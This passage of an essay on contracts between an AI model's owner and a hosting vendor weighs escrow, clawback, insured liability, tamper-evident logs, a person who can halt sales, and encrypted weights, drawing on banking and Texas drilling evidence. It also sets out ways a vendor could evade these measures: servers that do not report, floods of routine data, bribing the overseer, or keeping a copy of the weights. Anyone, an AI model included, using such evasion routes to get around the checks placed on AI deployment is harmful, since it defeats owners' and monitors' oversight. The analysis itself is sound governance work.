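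Even a valid bond may go unpaid. Bail agents in the United States promise a court that they will pay if a defendant doesn't return for trial. *All profit, no risk* (Sawyer, 2022), written for a group that campaigns against the industry, describes how agents avoid paying through grace periods, strict deadlines that the authorities must meet, and refunds. A vendor with good lawyers could do the same if it only promised to pay. The owner is safer if a bank already holds the cash and releases it when the arbitrator tells it to.

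### Holding back part of the share

Instead of asking for money at the start, the owner could put part of the vendor's share in escrow, where a third party holds it for some years and returns it only if nothing has gone wrong. Like a bond, this gives the vendor more to lose. Holding back half of the vendor's annual $24 million would build up $48 million after four years. That isn't enough to deter the vendor from accepting the doubtful customer, since a 2% chance of losing $48 million is an expected loss of less than $1 million. Holding back the whole share would build up only $96 million over the same period and leave the vendor nothing to pay its staff with. Escrow is also weakest in the first year, when the fund is almost empty.

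Escrow has a stronger effect at the end of a contract. A vendor in its final year would normally be tempted to put off security upgrades, but escrow keeps its last payments at risk for four years after it leaves.

A vendor that learns of a theft in the third year can defeat escrow by keeping quiet until the money is released. It might also insure itself against forfeiture, which would shift the loss to an insurer that can't see the vendor's work. The contract can forbid such insurance, and it can freeze all payments once an investigation begins.

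### Bankers' bonuses

Britain has applied similar rules to bankers' bonuses since the financial crisis of 2007–08. Deferral delays part of a bonus, malus cancels the delayed part before the banker receives it, and clawback takes back money already paid (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023, *Does the bonus cap work?*).

In October 2025, the regulators cut the minimum deferral for the most senior bankers from seven years to four, the minimum that now applies to all staff the rules cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) explains that banks had discovered 70% of recent bad outcomes within four years of the decisions behind them, but fewer than half within three. The authority relies on clawback and on freezing payments during investigations to deal with outcomes discovered later. If failures at an AI vendor surfaced at the same speed, four years of escrow would miss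 30% of them, and the vendor would need about $143 million at stake instead of $100 million. The theft of a model might take even longer to discover if the thief used the model quietly.

Laboratory evidence on whether such rules make people more careful is mixed. In an experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus and a cap on bonuses reduced risk-taking, but by much less when pay depended on beating other participants. A vendor that ranks its salespeople against each other could lose much of the effect. In *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, 153 students chose investments over two periods, and deferral made no difference to the risks they took at first. In the loan experiments, officers screened more carefully when their pay rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones, but deferring that pay weakened the effect.

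Employers can also change the rest of the contract. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, by Sakalauskaite and Harris, studied six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. It found some evidence that longer deferral was correlated with higher total pay and a smaller deferred portion, though other factors may explain this.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) models a bank whose shareholders want their bankers to take excessive risks because they expect the government to rescue the bank. A rule that defers bankers' pay makes every kind of incentive pay more expensive but doesn't change what the shareholders want, so they rewrite the contract terms it doesn't cover. The rule reliably reduces risk only if the delay is moderate and the bankers could find well-paid work elsewhere. A long enough delay always backfires. Hoffmann and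 colleagues would rather make shareholders put in more of their own money, so that they want less risk.

The same objection applies to an AI vendor if the government imposes escrow on a contract that both firms like as it is. The owner would gain $8 million from the doubtful customer and could offer the vendor a growth bonus to make up for the delayed pay. The objection is much weaker when a cautious owner is the one asking for escrow.

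### Taking money back

A clawback clause recovers money only if someone is willing to demand it. By 2013, over 60% of the 1,500 American companies in one broad stock index had a clawback policy. Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020), in *Where are the Clawbacks?*, looked at 6,736 corrections companies made to their published accounts between 2004 and 2019. About 500 of these involved alleged misconduct, but they could match only 15 of the 6,736 to a clawback the company itself began. Companies may fear a long lawsuit or worry about recruiting executives later. They also seem to dismiss executives instead, since a clawback was less likely when the chief executive or finance chief had left.

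Those years came before the current American rule. Since late 2023, listed companies have had to recover some executive pay after correcting their financial statements, even if no one misbehaved. Large recoveries also happened before the rule. In 2016, Wells Fargo's chief executive gave up more than $40 million after the bank's staff opened fake accounts, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016).

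Clawback terms may have an effect even if companies rarely use them, because executives may behave better to avoid them. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with such terms invested more conservatively and had steadier share prices. Christensen and colleagues suspect that any such benefit will fade as managers learn how seldom companies enforce the policies. They also cite research in which managers under a clawback policy stopped manipulating the accounts and instead changed real business decisions to meet short-term targets, which doesn't trigger a clawback. An owner should therefore prefer keeping money in escrow to relying on a right to reclaim it, particularly when it still needs the vendor's services.

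### Uncapped liability with insurance

The owner could also refuse to cap the vendor's liability for a failure. This targets the fourth premise directly by raising *L*, the vendor's share of the outside harm in the payoff formula. But a vendor can lose no more than it owns, so the contract would have to require insurance for the rest. It should also require payment to outside victims, since a promise to compensate the owner wouldn't cover them.

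In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Without insurance, drillers could use bankruptcy to escape the cost of spills and abandoned wells. Insurers based premiums on each driller's ability to pay and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

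The Texas rule is among the best evidence that making a firm pay for harm it causes others changes its behaviour. But insurers could base their prices on years of spills and leaking wells, and nobody has such a record for stolen AI models. If an insurer charges every vendor the same premium, a vendor can't lower its premium by being more careful.

The required amount can also be too low. *Fueling Failure*, a study by the campaign group Public Citizen of large fossil fuel bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020, reports that the drillers had bought $281 million of bonds to cover environmental liabilities they themselves estimated at $1.6 billion. A vendor could lobby for a similarly small sum, or sign the contract through a subsidiary that owns little. The owner can require the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

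### Logs outside the vendor's control

The third premise, that others cannot fully see how well the vendor does its oversight, is weaker if the servers send a record of each use straight to the owner and to an outside monitor. Each record can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone later deletes an entry, the fingerprint in the next record will no longer match the record before it.

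Better records also make the other terms cheaper. In the bond example, tracing every disaster instead of half of them cuts the necessary bond from $200 million to $100 million. At the earlier interest rates, that saves $5 million a year, so logging that achieved this would be worth up to that much even without other benefits. Dickens and colleagues similarly conclude that when law or fairness limits the size of a bond, employers have to spend more on monitoring, pay higher wages or both.

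A vendor could still run some requests on servers that don't report, or send so much routine data that nobody finds the important part. The owner can compare the logs with electricity use and customers' bills to catch missing traffic. Protecting customers' privacy is harder. The monitor could receive only times, amounts and automatic warnings, and request the text when something looks wrong, but it would then miss misuse that set off no warning.

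### A person who can stop sales

The contract could also give someone else the power to cut off a customer or the whole service. If that person earns the same salary either way, sales lost to good oversight no longer affect their decision, which weakens the second premise. When Claude launched on Foundry, Microsoft and Anthropic could each cut off its customers there, but both earned money from every customer, so neither met this condition.

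The vendor might bribe the person to stay silent, and would pay up to $2 million to keep the doubtful customer. Suppose the job pays $100,000 a year more than the person could earn elsewhere and lasts another ten years, so dismissal would cost $1 million. If a bribe has a 50% chance of being discovered, the person would lose $500,000 on average, and by Becker and Stigler's reasoning a larger bribe could work. Promising the person a well-paid job at the vendor would be safer for both than a bribe. Higher pay, a pension that a corrupt official would forfeit and a ban on later working for the vendor would all help prevent such deals.

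A slow or misleading vendor is probably a bigger danger than a corrupt one, because the person who can order sales to stop relies on the vendor to report problems and obey the order. One solution is to make the servers require a new electronic permission every day, so that sales end unless the person renews it. The vendor would then have to supply whatever information the person wants in order to keep selling. But a mistake or an illness could also halt the service, losing about $330,000 in sales a day, so a deputy would need the same power.

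### Taking back the model

If the owner can take back custody and hire another vendor, a careless vendor risks its future income, which weakens the fourth premise. With five years left and no running costs, the vendor in the example has $120 million of future pay at stake, more than the $100 million needed to deter the doubtful customer if someone traces every disaster. With two years left, it has only $48 million at stake.

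The threat to leave works only if the contract lets the owner leave and the owner would actually do it. Anthropic's main cloud agreements make leaving hard. If moving the model takes three months, the owner loses $24 million of its own share, so it will probably tolerate any fault that costs it less than that. The vendor can slow the move by using proprietary software or by signing customers to contracts in its own name. Having a second company with the equipment ready would shorten the move, and so would customer contracts that transfer to any new vendor.

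Taking back a model is also less final than taking back a mine, because the vendor could keep a copy of the weights and the owner would have no sure way of knowing. The best protection is for the owner to encrypt the weights from the first day, so that they run only inside secure chips and only with keys it controls, and then withdraw the keys when the contract ends. Until then, the vendor's engineers would still have physical possession of the chips and might find a way to extract the weights.
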